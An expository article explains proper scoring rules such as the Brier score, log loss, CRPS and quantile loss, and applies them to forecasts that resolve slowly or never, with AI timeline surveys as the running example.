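# Scoring rules for probability forecasts that resolve slowly or never, with their use for AI timelines

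## What makes a scoring rule reward honesty, and what does it need in order to work?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Meteorologists, economists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to compare forecasters and to give them a reason to report what they believe. These rules all need an outcome, but for many questions about artificial intelligence the outcome is years or decades away, and for some it will never be available.

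The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at most work. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the December 2024 round, which surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Together they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The 2016 respondents had said 2061. Forecasts of related milestones fall well before and well after 2042. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for artificial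 general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century at all. A respondent who worked on the question for a week and one who guessed in ten seconds both give a year, and for most of these dates nobody can yet tell which forecast came from whom.

### The definition

A probability forecast gives each possible answer a number between 0 and 1. Resolution means declaring the answer by criteria fixed in advance. The scoring rule then gives the forecast a score, S(P, y), where P is the forecast and y is the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats the score as a loss, so lower is better. Older work often uses the opposite sign.

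Now suppose a forecaster believes Q but may report anything. Write S(P, Q) for the loss they should expect from reporting P, that is, the average of S(P, y) over outcomes weighted by their own belief Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, which means that every other report does worse. The word "strictly" matters. A rule under which everybody loses one point whatever they say is proper, since honesty costs nothing extra, and it is useless.

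### A binary example

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred can reward dishonesty. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability of r scores r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. Their expected score is 0.3r + 0.7(1 − r), or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as r rises, so they do best by reporting 0%, which scores 0.70 on average, compared with 0.58 for the honest report of 30%.

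The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives a similar warning, using a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance averages 0.72 under this payment by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%. The rule pushes every report towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the forecaster's belief, so a reader who sees "0%" cannot tell whether the forecaster believed 5% or 45%.

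The Brier score removes the temptation by squaring. The loss is (r − y)², with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The same forecaster now expects to lose

L(r) = 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r².

The derivative is −0.6(1 − r) + 1.4r, which simplifies to 2r − 0.6. It is zero at r = 0.3, which is a minimum because the second derivative is positive. Honestly reporting 30% gives an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

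For a forecaster who believes q and reports r, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is tiny when the report is close to the belief. Reporting 25% instead of 30% adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss. Strict properness therefore makes the honest report the best one, but a forecaster with an outside reason to shade a number, such as a reputation for boldness, loses very little by doing so.

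The original motive came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could find it easier to study the verification formula than the weather, and so end up "hedging" or "playing the system". In the paper's example, rain fell on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30% every time. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and this constant forecast gets 0.42, twice the 0.21 above. A constant 20% would have got 0.44. The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet days from dry ones to some extent, got 0.19.

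Waghmare and Ziegel credit Good (1952) with the other classic rule, log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The tournament site Good Judgment Open uses Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule with the sign reversed so that higher scores are better.

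Scoring rules reward honesty only on average. If the right probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 0% beats the honest one on seven out of ten such questions, with a loss of 0 against 0.09. On the other three, the forecaster who says 0% loses 1 and the honest one loses 0.49, so the honest forecaster has the lower total loss over the ten, 2.1 against 3. Metaculus therefore treats scores on individual questions as uninformative. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, so even knowing exactly when it happened would give only weak evidence about who had forecast it well.

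Scholars also disagree about whether scoring should reward honesty when the stakes are extreme. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) report that some scholars consider underestimating a threat to human survival a far worse mistake than overestimating it, and want the scoring to reflect this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would rather have policy-makers account for the asymmetry later, when they decide what to do with the forecasts. Their position is stronger because weighting the score distorts the forecasts. If a missed catastrophe counted ten times as heavily in the Brier score, a forecaster who believed 1% would get the best expected score by reporting about 9%. A reader who knew the weighting could convert the 9% back, but only if every forecaster had responded to it exactly, and some would presumably still report 1%.

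### Forecasting a date

A forecast of when something will happen needs more than one number. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts and skilled forecasters in its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), when AGI would arrive. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

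A person who held exactly those views could plot them as a cumulative curve, with years along the bottom and, above each year, the probability that AGI has arrived by then. The curve starts near zero, reaches 25% in 2039, 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and never falls. A percentile is the year in which the curve reaches a given height, so the 25th percentile is 2039 and the 50th, or median, is 2050. The density is the curve's steepness, measured as probability per year. It averages 2.3 percentage points a year between 2039 and 2050 and 1.7 over the next fifteen years. Forecasters need the density because any exact moment has a probability of zero, so a rule that used only the probability of the exact moment of arrival would have nothing to score.

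Our imaginary forecaster's probabilities assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Dropping the assumption means multiplying each cumulative probability by 0.8, which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The forecaster's even-odds year then falls between 2050 and 2065, later than the 2050 a headline would report. The remaining 20% is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, and a scoring rule has to account for it.

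### Four ways for the outcome to be missing

A long delay alone does not stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honesty. Multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change the best report, so a forecaster who values a payment in 2060 at a tenth of its face value still does best by being honest. But the delay reduces the return on effort. Karger and colleagues expect people who must wait ten or twenty years for their results to feel less accountable for accuracy, and they cite earlier work by Tetlock in which delayed feedback was associated with stronger, more theory-driven forecasts.

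A subtler problem arises when the delay depends on the answer. "Will it happen before 2060?" can resolve yes in any year, but it can resolve no only at the end. Suppose our 30% forecaster cares half as much about a loss in 2060 as about one that arrives soon, and expects any yes to come soon. They now minimise 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.35r² by reporting 46%, so their impatience has made the Brier score improper.

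**Some questions are too vague to judge.** AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". No public record shows whether machines could do every task, including those they haven't been adopted for, so a judge would have to guess.

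The respondents seem to have trouble with the wording. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, the even-odds year for this was 2098, 56 years after the one for machines being able to do every task, though one would expect the first to follow soon after the second. The survey team could not fully explain the gap. In the 2023 round it was about 69 years, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes to framing. If specialists can give dates half a century apart for two such similar descriptions, two judges could well disagree about whether a milestone had been reached.

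Waiting settles this kind of dispute only in extreme cases. If machines end up doing all paid work, everyone will agree that the threshold has been crossed, but they may never agree on the year. The question writer has to prevent the dispute at the start, by setting tighter criteria or naming a judge. LEAP does both. It defines AGI as a system that is on sale, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The question then resolves on whether more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists, which guarantees an answer but makes it a matter of opinion.

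**The question is counterfactual.** Policy-makers often want to know what would happen if they took some action, but we can observe only the outcome of the policy they choose. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. An organiser could ask for expected deaths with and without a mandate, score the forecast that matched what the government did, and cancel the other. But mandates are more likely where the epidemic is bad, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. The scored forecasts would reflect the correlation between mandates and deaths, while policy-makers need to know the effect of mandates on deaths.

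No later event fills this gap. Some AI forecasts are exposed to it because they are conditional. For their 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If somebody does, and 2027 passes without the predicted event, the forecast will have been neither right nor wrong.

**For some questions, nobody will be left to give or receive a reward.** Since March 2022, Metaculus has carried the question *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022) while Earth remains habitable. Ninety-three forecasters have put the chance at 40%, and resolution is scheduled for 1 January 3001. The prospect of a score can hardly have motivated them to answer.

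Even a strictly proper scoring rule penalises honest forecasts of extinction risk if it can be applied only when humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity has a 10% chance of dying out by 2100 and reports a probability r. If humanity survives, the forecaster has a Brier loss of r². If it dies out, no one is left to bear a loss. The expected loss is therefore 0.9r², which is lowest when r is zero. Zero is also the best report for a forecaster who believes the chance is 90%.

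So a later outcome can fully solve the problem only for questions that resolve far in the future, and only if the forecaster is willing to wait. One remedy is partial or delayed scoring, which scores forecasts against what is known so far, such as the fact that an event has not yet happened, or the nearer events that should precede it. The other is consensus scoring, which scores forecasts against other people's reports instead of the outcome. These reports are available immediately for all four kinds of question, but scoring against them risks rewarding an error that everybody shares.

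## How do you score a whole distribution over a date or a quantity?

The Brier score deals with one probability at a time, but a forecast of a date contains a probability for every date. Take two forecasts of when some AI milestone will arrive. Forecast A is uniform from the start of 2028 to the start of 2048, which gives each year a 5% chance. Forecast B is uniform from the start of 2031 to the start of 2035, which gives each year a 25% chance. If the milestone arrives in 2033, B should get the better score, because its range was narrower and still included the date. If the milestone arrives at the start of 2037, B missed by only two years, but it gave that date no chance, while A's range included it. How much B should lose for that depends on the scoring rule.

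### Log loss

For a quantity that can take any value, log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome:

−ln f(y),

where f is the forecast's density and y is the date on which the event happened. A's density is 0.05 per year throughout its range, so A loses −ln 0.05 = 3.00 whether the milestone arrives in 2033 or 2037. B loses −ln 0.25 = 1.39 in the first case. In the second, its density is zero and its loss is infinite.

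A log loss means little by itself. A density above 1 per year gives a negative loss, so zero is not the best possible score. The difference between two losses is easier to interpret. In 2033, B's loss is 1.61 lower than A's, which is ln 5, because B's density at the outcome was five times A's.

Log loss is strictly proper. Suppose the forecaster believes the density q and reports f. The extra loss they should expect from reporting f instead of q is

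∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/f(x)) dx.

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. With t = f(x)/q(x), the average of ln(f/q) over the forecaster's belief can't exceed the average of f/q − 1, which is at most zero because f adds up to 1. Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when f and q are the same. Somebody who believes B and reports A expects to lose an extra 1.61, while somebody who believes A and reports B expects an infinite loss, since A gives an 80% chance to dates that B excludes.

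Tournaments usually prevent infinite losses. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecaster's curve, on a scale where a flat forecast has height 1. The worst possible loss on a date inside the question's range is then about 4.6 more than the flat forecast's loss. The site also limits how sharply a curve can peak. Forecasters still minimize their expected loss by reporting their true beliefs if they treat the curve with the layer included as their report, but they can't report a height below 0.01.

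### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, turns a date forecast into a long series of yes-or-no forecasts. Choose a date x and ask whether the event will have happened by then. The forecast's cumulative curve F(x) gives the probability of yes, and the true answer is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The Brier score for that date is the squared gap between the two. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible date:

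CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is the true answer, 1 or 0.

If the milestone arrives in 2033, B's curve has already climbed to one half, too early, and then stays below 1 until 2035. The squared gaps add up to 0.33 years. The unit is years because the sum multiplies squared probabilities by lengths of time. If the milestone arrives in 2037, B's curve reaches 1 in 2035 and is completely wrong for the next two years, so the total is 1.33 + 2 = 3.33. A scores 2.92 in the first case and 1.72 in the second. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) gives the CRPS directly as w(p² − p + 1/3) for a uniform forecast w years wide, with the event a fraction p of the way through.

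CRPS is strictly proper because the Brier score is. At each date, misreporting adds the squared gap between report and belief to the expected loss. The sum of these squared gaps over all dates is the squared distance between the reported and believed curves, which is zero only when the curves coincide.

CRPS can also be written using two dates, X and X′, drawn independently from the forecast. It equals the average distance between X and the outcome, minus half the average distance between X and X′. For A and an event in 2033, that is 6.25 − 3.33 = 2.92 years. The subtraction offsets the penalty for spreading probability over many dates. Without it, forecasters would always get their best expected score by reporting a single date, their median. When a forecaster does name a single date, the subtracted term is zero and CRPS is the number of years by which they missed.

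### Quantile loss

Many surveys ask for a few percentiles instead of a curve. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores each percentile separately. For a level a, such as 0.25 for the 25th percentile, a reported date q and an outcome y, the loss is

a(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − a)(q − y) if it is below.

For a reported 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.25 for each year the event comes after the reported date and 0.75 for each year it comes before. In general, for the percentile at level a, moving the reported date q slightly later lowers the penalty by a per unit if the event comes after q and raises it by 1 − a per unit if the event comes before. The expected change is F(q) − a per unit, where F is the forecaster's own cumulative curve. This is negative while F(q) is below a, so the forecaster should move the date later until F(q) = a, which is the definition of the percentile.

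At the median the two penalties are equal, so quantile loss is half the absolute error. A contest that ranks single-date forecasts by how many years they missed therefore rewards people for giving their medians. Ranking by squared error rewards them for giving their means, which can be much later when a forecast has a long tail.

A's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 2033, 2038 and 2043, and B's are 2032, 2033 and 2034. The table shows the average loss over these three percentiles, alongside the other two scores. Lower is better for all three scores.

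| Forecast and arrival date | Log loss | CRPS, years | Average quantile loss, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2033 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 1.67 |
| B, 2033 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| A, 2037 | 3.00 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| B, 2037 | infinite | 3.33 | 1.83 |

The scores in the last two columns are closely related. For A in 2037, twice the average quantile loss is 2.00 years. With nineteen levels, from 5% to 95%, that figure falls to 1.79, and the full CRPS is 1.72. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) notes that quantile loss converges to the CRPS as an evenly spaced grid of levels gets finer.

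### The convex function behind each score

A single construction produces every proper score, including log loss and CRPS. It is easiest to see on a yes-or-no question. Each possible report has one loss if the answer is yes and another if it is no, so its expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief. Under the Brier score, the line for a report of 50% is flat at 0.25, because that report has the same loss either way. The line for a report of 0% rises from 0 to 1 as the forecaster's belief in yes goes from 0% to 100%.

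When the lines for all reports are drawn together, their lower edge is the dome q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 and shows the smallest expected loss available at each belief. The line for 30% touches the dome at 30% and lies above it everywhere else, so a person who believes 30% minimizes their expected loss by reporting 30%. The same holds for every other belief, which makes the rule proper.

Every proper rule has such a dome, because the lower edge of any set of straight lines curves downwards. One can also build a proper rule from any dome by taking its tangent lines and reading the losses off their two ends. The rule is strictly proper if the dome has no straight stretches. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove this for forecasts of anything, including dates, under a mild condition on infinite scores. They treat scores as rewards,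 which turns the dome upside down, so in their theorem proper scores correspond to convex functions of the forecast.

There are therefore infinitely many proper scores, and choosing one means choosing which probabilities to penalize mistakes at most heavily. The more sharply the dome bends at some probability, the more a forecaster loses by misreporting there. The Brier dome bends equally everywhere. Reporting 0.1% when you believe 1% adds 0.00008 to your expected Brier loss, and so does reporting 49.1% when you believe 50%. Under log loss, the first misreport adds 0.014 and the second adds 0.00016, almost ninety times less. Metaculus says it uses logarithmic scores for this reason. It wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where these scores are more sensitive.

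### Should a near miss earn credit?

In the table, A's log loss is 3.00 in both years, but its CRPS is lower in 2037. Log loss is local, meaning it uses only the forecast's density at the outcome. CRPS uses the whole distribution, so A scores better in 2037, which is close to its median.

Statisticians have long argued over which behaviour is right. The argument can't arise for a yes-or-no question, because the probability of yes fixes the probability of no and so every score is local. With three or more possible answers, log loss is the only smooth proper score that is local. To see why, suppose the loss is a smooth function s of the probability q given to the correct answer. If honest reporting minimises the expected loss, then moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another must leave that loss unchanged, to first order, at the honest report. The product q·s′(q) must therefore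 be the same for every answer, and only logarithms satisfy that. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of this proof for densities and credit the result to Bernardo (1979). It shows that log loss is the only smooth proper score based solely on the density at the outcome, up to a constant and a multiple.

Suppose a third forecaster was certain that the milestone would come between 2091 and 2095. If it comes in 2037, both this forecaster and B have infinite log losses, or the same finite loss with a floor like Metaculus's. CRPS gives B a loss of 3.33 years for missing by two years, and the third forecaster a loss of 55.33 years for missing by 54. A person who had planned around B's forecast would have been roughly ready, so it seems perverse for a score to ignore how far off a forecast was.

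CRPS is also less affected by a few outlying outcomes than log loss is, which is partly why *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), an econometrics paper, reports it alongside log scores. Log loss can also depend heavily on the exact height of the forecast curve at the actual outcome. If someone drew the curve by dragging a slider, that height may reflect how the slider works as much as what they believe.

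**The case for locality.** Du (2020) replies in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that closeness to the outcome, as CRPS measures it, is a poor guide to how probable a forecast made that outcome. The argument uses forecasts with two humps and also applies to dates. Suppose forecast C puts half its probability evenly on 2029 to 2031 and half on 2035 to 2037, as someone might who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall for years. Forecast D has the same shape three years later, on 2032 to 2034 and 2038 to 2040. The milestone arrives in 2033. C gave that date no probability and D gave it a density of 25% a year, yet C gets the better CRPS, 1.33 years against D's 1.58 (lower is better).

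This happens because, for a fixed forecast, CRPS is lowest when the event falls at the forecast's median. C's median lies in its empty gap, so C would get its best score from an outcome it rules out. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when the event falls at the forecast's peak. Du therefore rejects the common claim that CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome. Moving some of a forecast's probability closer to the outcome without crossing it does improve the CRPS, but when two forecasts are compared, the one with more probability near the outcome doesn't always score better.

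Du also points out that log loss has a meaning outside the contest. Suppose a gambler repeatedly divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, at odds a bookmaker set from another forecast. The gambler's money grows at a rate equal to the average difference in log loss between the two forecasts. With base-2 logarithms, a difference of one bit means that one forecast gave twice as much probability to what happened as the other did. A difference in CRPS doesn't show how much more probability one forecast gave to the outcome.

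C would still have been more useful than D for judging whether the milestone would arrive before most deadlines after 2033. By the start of 2033, C gave a 50% chance that the milestone had arrived, while D gave only 25% and did not reach 100% until 2040. Which score is fairer to C therefore depends on whether the forecast's reader cares about deadlines or particular years.

**Why not add the credit to log loss?** The organisers of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's influenza forecasting contests tried. They wanted to measure accuracy of practical significance, so their score took the logarithm of the probability given to the correct week plus the weeks on either side. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows that this made the score improper. Someone who thinks the flu season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with a one-third chance each,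 expects a loss of 0.27 from saying so. Claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a loss of zero, because week 4 is next to both of the others. (The contests reversed the sign, so that higher was better.)

Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos had submitted for the 2016/17 season. Rewriting them to suit the score improved the average score on all seven targets. For the flu level one week ahead, the loss fell from 0.30 to 0.19. But the rewritten forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would have been little use to a health official. Bracher doubts that anyone cheated on purpose, but a team tuning its software to get good scores could produce such distortions without noticing. CRPS also gives some credit for probability placed near the outcome, but it doesn't reward these distortions because it is strictly proper.

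Metaculus surveyed its users about whether to use a local score or a whole-curve score. Many found it counterintuitive that local scores give no reward for being close, and many found whole-curve scores unintuitive for forecasts with two humps. The responses were fairly split, and Metaculus kept its local score.

Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call the choice "ultimately subjective". That seems right for statistics in general, but one consideration favours including log loss when scoring AI forecasts. CRPS hardly distinguishes "impossible" from "unlikely". Suppose B had put 1% of its probability on the twenty years after 2035. With an arrival in 2037, its CRPS would have fallen only from 3.33 to 3.27 years, while its log loss would have fallen from infinity to 7.60. If improbable outcomes are the reason for asking for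 a forecast, CRPS alone is not enough. Du recommends only that an evaluation include log loss, whatever else it includes.

### Years, months and other scales

If the organiser measures time in months instead of years, every density falls by a factor of twelve, so every log loss rises by ln 12, or 2.48. A and B now lose 5.48 and 3.87 on an arrival in 2033, but the difference is still 1.61. The same is true of any smooth re-expression of the quantity, because it multiplies everyone's density at the outcome by the same factor. The ratio between two forecasters' densities, and therefore the difference between their log losses, does not depend on the units.

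CRPS depends on the units. Going from years to months multiplies it by twelve, to 35 months for A and 4 for B. This doesn't change the ranking within a single question, but a nonlinear change of scale can. Suppose one forecaster says the milestone is exactly two years away, another says seven, and it arrives after four. The first scores better, having missed by two years rather than three. On a logarithmic scale, which measures error as a ratio, the first was off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 1.75, so the second scores better. Du gives a similar example in which two wind forecasts can be expressed as speed or as power, which varies with the cube of speed, without changing the information they contain. For wind speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, CRPS ranks one forecast first when both are expressed as speed and the other first when both are expressed as power.

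This is better seen as a consequence of counting distance, which requires a scale, than as a reason to distrust the score, although Du regards it as one. Years are a sensible scale for a deadline. For quantities that range over many powers of ten, such as the computing power used to train a model, an organiser would normally want to score the logarithm, and should announce that in advance.

Scale causes more trouble when organisers average scores over many questions. Someone who believes forecast A expects a CRPS of 3.33 years, and someone who believes B expects 0.67, because A is five times as wide. Questions with very uncertain dates can therefore outweigh the rest in a plain average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe Bolin and Wallin's scaled version of the CRPS, which corrects for this.

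### When two proper scores disagree about who is better

Under any proper score, a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities will come first in the long run. Real forecasters never have exactly the right probabilities, and properness doesn't guarantee how they will rank against each other.

Du gives an example that translates easily into dates. Suppose that the right forecast is a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years. Two forecasters have the right centre, but one is too cautious, with a standard deviation of twenty years, and the other is too confident, with a standard deviation of five years. The table shows each forecaster's expected loss.

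| Forecaster | Expected log loss | Expected CRPS, years |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 years | 3.72 | 5.64 |
| Too cautious, 20 years | 4.04 | 6.56 |
| Too confident, 5 years | 4.53 | 6.10 |

Log loss ranks the cautious forecaster second, while CRPS ranks the confident one second. These rankings are based on expected scores, so more data would not remove the disagreement. The spherical score, a third proper rule in Du's comparison, rates the two as equal. Du warns that the example does not show that log loss favours wide forecasts in general. Still, log loss punishes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Young suggests in *Scoring Rules*, an Alignment Forum entry, that this may tempt forecasters to err on the side of caution, although doing so would not improve their score on average.

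An organiser who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the forecasts can sometimes determine who wins. Announcing the rule beforehand prevents this. Publishing scores under a second rule as well shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of rule.

### Giving some probability to "never"

A and B both assume that the milestone will arrive. If a forecaster thinks it may never arrive, or may arrive only after the last date on offer, their cumulative curve stays below 1, and neither formula works for that forecast as it stands. "Never" has no density, and Krüger and colleagues list a finite mean among the conditions for CRPS, but a forecast with some chance of "never" doesn't have one.

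Log loss still works with one small change, which is to count "not by the last date" as one more possible answer, with probability m. If the event happens at a date y within the range, the loss is −ln f(y) as before, except that the density now adds up to 1 − m. If it doesn't, the loss is −ln m. The rule is still strictly proper. Metaculus does much the same, scoring an outcome beyond the range as if the question were binary. Switching from years to months changes f(y) but not m. This does no harm, because the resulting shift in the loss depends only on the outcome and is the same for every forecaster.

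With log loss, an organiser can also split the question into whether the event will happen by 2100 and, if so, when. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, given that, a 25% chance that it arrives in the eleven years between 2039 and 2050. If a forecaster with these views spreads the 25% evenly over those years and AGI arrives in 2045, the loss is 0.22 on the first question and 3.78 on the second. The total, calculated from unrounded losses, is 4.01, the same as the loss on the combined curve. If AGI has not arrived by 2100, the organiser cancels the second question and the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

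With CRPS, the organiser has to stop adding up the error at some final date. Otherwise a forecaster who gave 20% to "never" would be wrong by 0.2 in every year after the event, and the total would grow without limit. Stopping there is the same as treating anything later as if it happened on the final date. The rule stays proper, so the forecaster has a reason to report the curve honestly up to that date. Jordan and colleagues provide formulas for several common distributions with a lump of probability at the end.

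Take a forecaster who scales A down to 80% and gives the remaining 20% to "not by 2050", with 2050 as the final date.

| Forecast and outcome | Log loss | CRPS up to 2050, years |
|---|---|---|
| A, arrives in 2033 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| A with 20% for later or never, arrives in 2033 | 3.22 | 4.35 |
| A, no arrival by 2050 | infinite | 8.67 |
| A with 20% for later or never, no arrival by 2050 | 1.61 | 5.55 |

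The extra 20% slightly increases the penalty if the milestone arrives early and reduces it if it doesn't. Under CRPS, the penalty also depends on the final date. Suppose the organiser chooses 2100 instead, and the forecaster gives the same 20% to "not by 2100". If the milestone arrives in 2033, the forecast is wrong by 0.2 for another fifty years, which adds 0.2² × 50 = 2 years to the CRPS, for a total of 6.35. CRPS is proper with any final date the organiser fixes in advance, but a later date increases the penalty for doubting arrival when the milestone comes early. The later date does not change the log loss for a 2033 arrival.

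If the final date is 2100, the scores reward an accurate total probability for "after 2100" and "never" combined, but a forecaster can divide that total between the two in any way without changing the score. Any other final date has the same problem. Asking separately about "never" would not help, because there is no date on which that answer could be declared correct.

### What a few percentiles leave out

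Percentiles show how much probability lies between two dates, but not where in that interval it lies. The 80% version of the median expert's forecast puts 20% between 2039 and 2050. If the forecaster spreads that 20% evenly over the interval, an arrival in 2045 gives a log loss of 4.01. If they spread all of it evenly between 2044 and 2046, the loss is 2.30. An organiser who has only the percentiles must draw a curve through them to compute a log loss, so the score partly depends on the curve the organiser chooses. CRPS is less sensitive to this choice because the percentiles fix the cumulative curve at both ends of the interval, so two curves through the same points can differ by at most 0.2 anywhere between them.

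Quantile loss barely constrains a forecast beyond the outermost percentiles it scores. For example, a second forecast could match A up to 2043 but spread its last 25% evenly over the following century instead of the following five years. It would have the same quartiles as A, and so the same average quantile loss whatever happens. Yet it would give a 23% chance to an arrival after 2050, where A gives none, and its mean would be about twelve years later. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that scores built from a summary of a forecast are typically proper but not strictly proper. Here, a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting the quartiles, but has no incentive to report the rest of their beliefs accurately.

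Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles narrows the gap, but the same problem remains beyond them. These percentiles also give little evidence about skill. If the forecasts are good, the event comes later than the 95th percentile on only one question in twenty, so telling a good 95th percentile from a careless one takes a great many questions.

Even a full curve would not entirely solve this. Waghmare and Ziegel report a result by Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) that, under weak conditions, proper scores cannot assess the tails of a forecast. If a forecast's late dates become improbable very quickly, mixing in one part in a million of a forecast with a much longer tail barely changes the expected score. But far enough into the future, almost all the remaining probability comes from the added forecast.

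Because CRPS is a sum of Brier scores across dates, organisers can give more weight to the dates they care about, for instance by doubling the weight of every date before 2035. The score remains proper as long as they fix the weights beforehand. Weighting by what happened would not work, for the same reason that penalising missed catastrophes more heavily distorts a Brier score. Organisers can also ask about the tail directly, for instance by asking for the chance that the event will not have happened by 2100. Every forecaster can answer that, whereas a forecaster who gives 20% to "never" cannot give a 95th percentile, because there is no date by which they think the event is 95% likely to have happened.

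## How can a forecaster be scored before a distant outcome arrives?

If someone discounts future money at 5% a year, $1,000 paid in 2050, 24 years from now, is worth about $310 to them today. Suppose an organiser deducts $10,000 from a forecaster's pay for each point of Brier loss, and a week of research would lower the forecaster's expected loss by 0.02. The research is worth $200 to the forecaster if the organiser pays at once and $62 if the organiser pays in 2050. The delay doesn't change which probability is best for the forecaster to report unless its length depends on the answer.

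### When an early answer brings early payment

A platform that pays when a question resolves will pay early if the event comes early, so the outcome determines how much each score is worth today. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain what happens when a weight of this kind multiplies a proper score. They were concerned with the habit of judging forecasters only on crises and disasters, and they credit the result to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011). If a forecaster believes the density q(y) and the organiser multiplies the loss by w(y), the best report is

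f(y) = w(y)q(y) / ∫ w(z)q(z) dz,

which is belief times weight, rescaled to add up to 1. The weighted expected loss counts each outcome w(y)q(y) times. Apart from a constant, that is the ordinary expected loss of a person who believes the rescaled distribution, and a proper rule makes that person report it.

For delayed payments, w(y) is the present value of a dollar paid on date y. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a payment in 2050 is worth 0.377 times as much as one in 2030. If a forecaster under log scoring believes 2030 and 2050 are each 50% likely, the weighted beliefs are 0.500 and 0.188. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the forecaster's best report, which is 73% for 2030 and 27% for 2050.

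If a forecaster's belief is a bell curve, discounting makes the best report the same curve moved earlier by roughly the discount rate times the square of the standard deviation. Someone whose belief is centred on 2040 does best to report a curve centred on 2039 if the standard deviation is five years, or on 2035 if it is ten. The least certain forecasters therefore have the most to gain from naming earlier dates, and a reader cannot correct for this without knowing each forecaster's discount rate.

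An organiser could add interest to late payments, but this removes the distortion only if the interest rate matches the forecaster's discount rate. At 5% interest, a forecaster who discounts at 10% would still report 72% and 28%.

### Paying for forecasts of extinction

Extinction is the extreme case. Nobody would survive to receive a payment, so its present value is zero, and adding interest leaves it at zero. The best report is therefore a probability of zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

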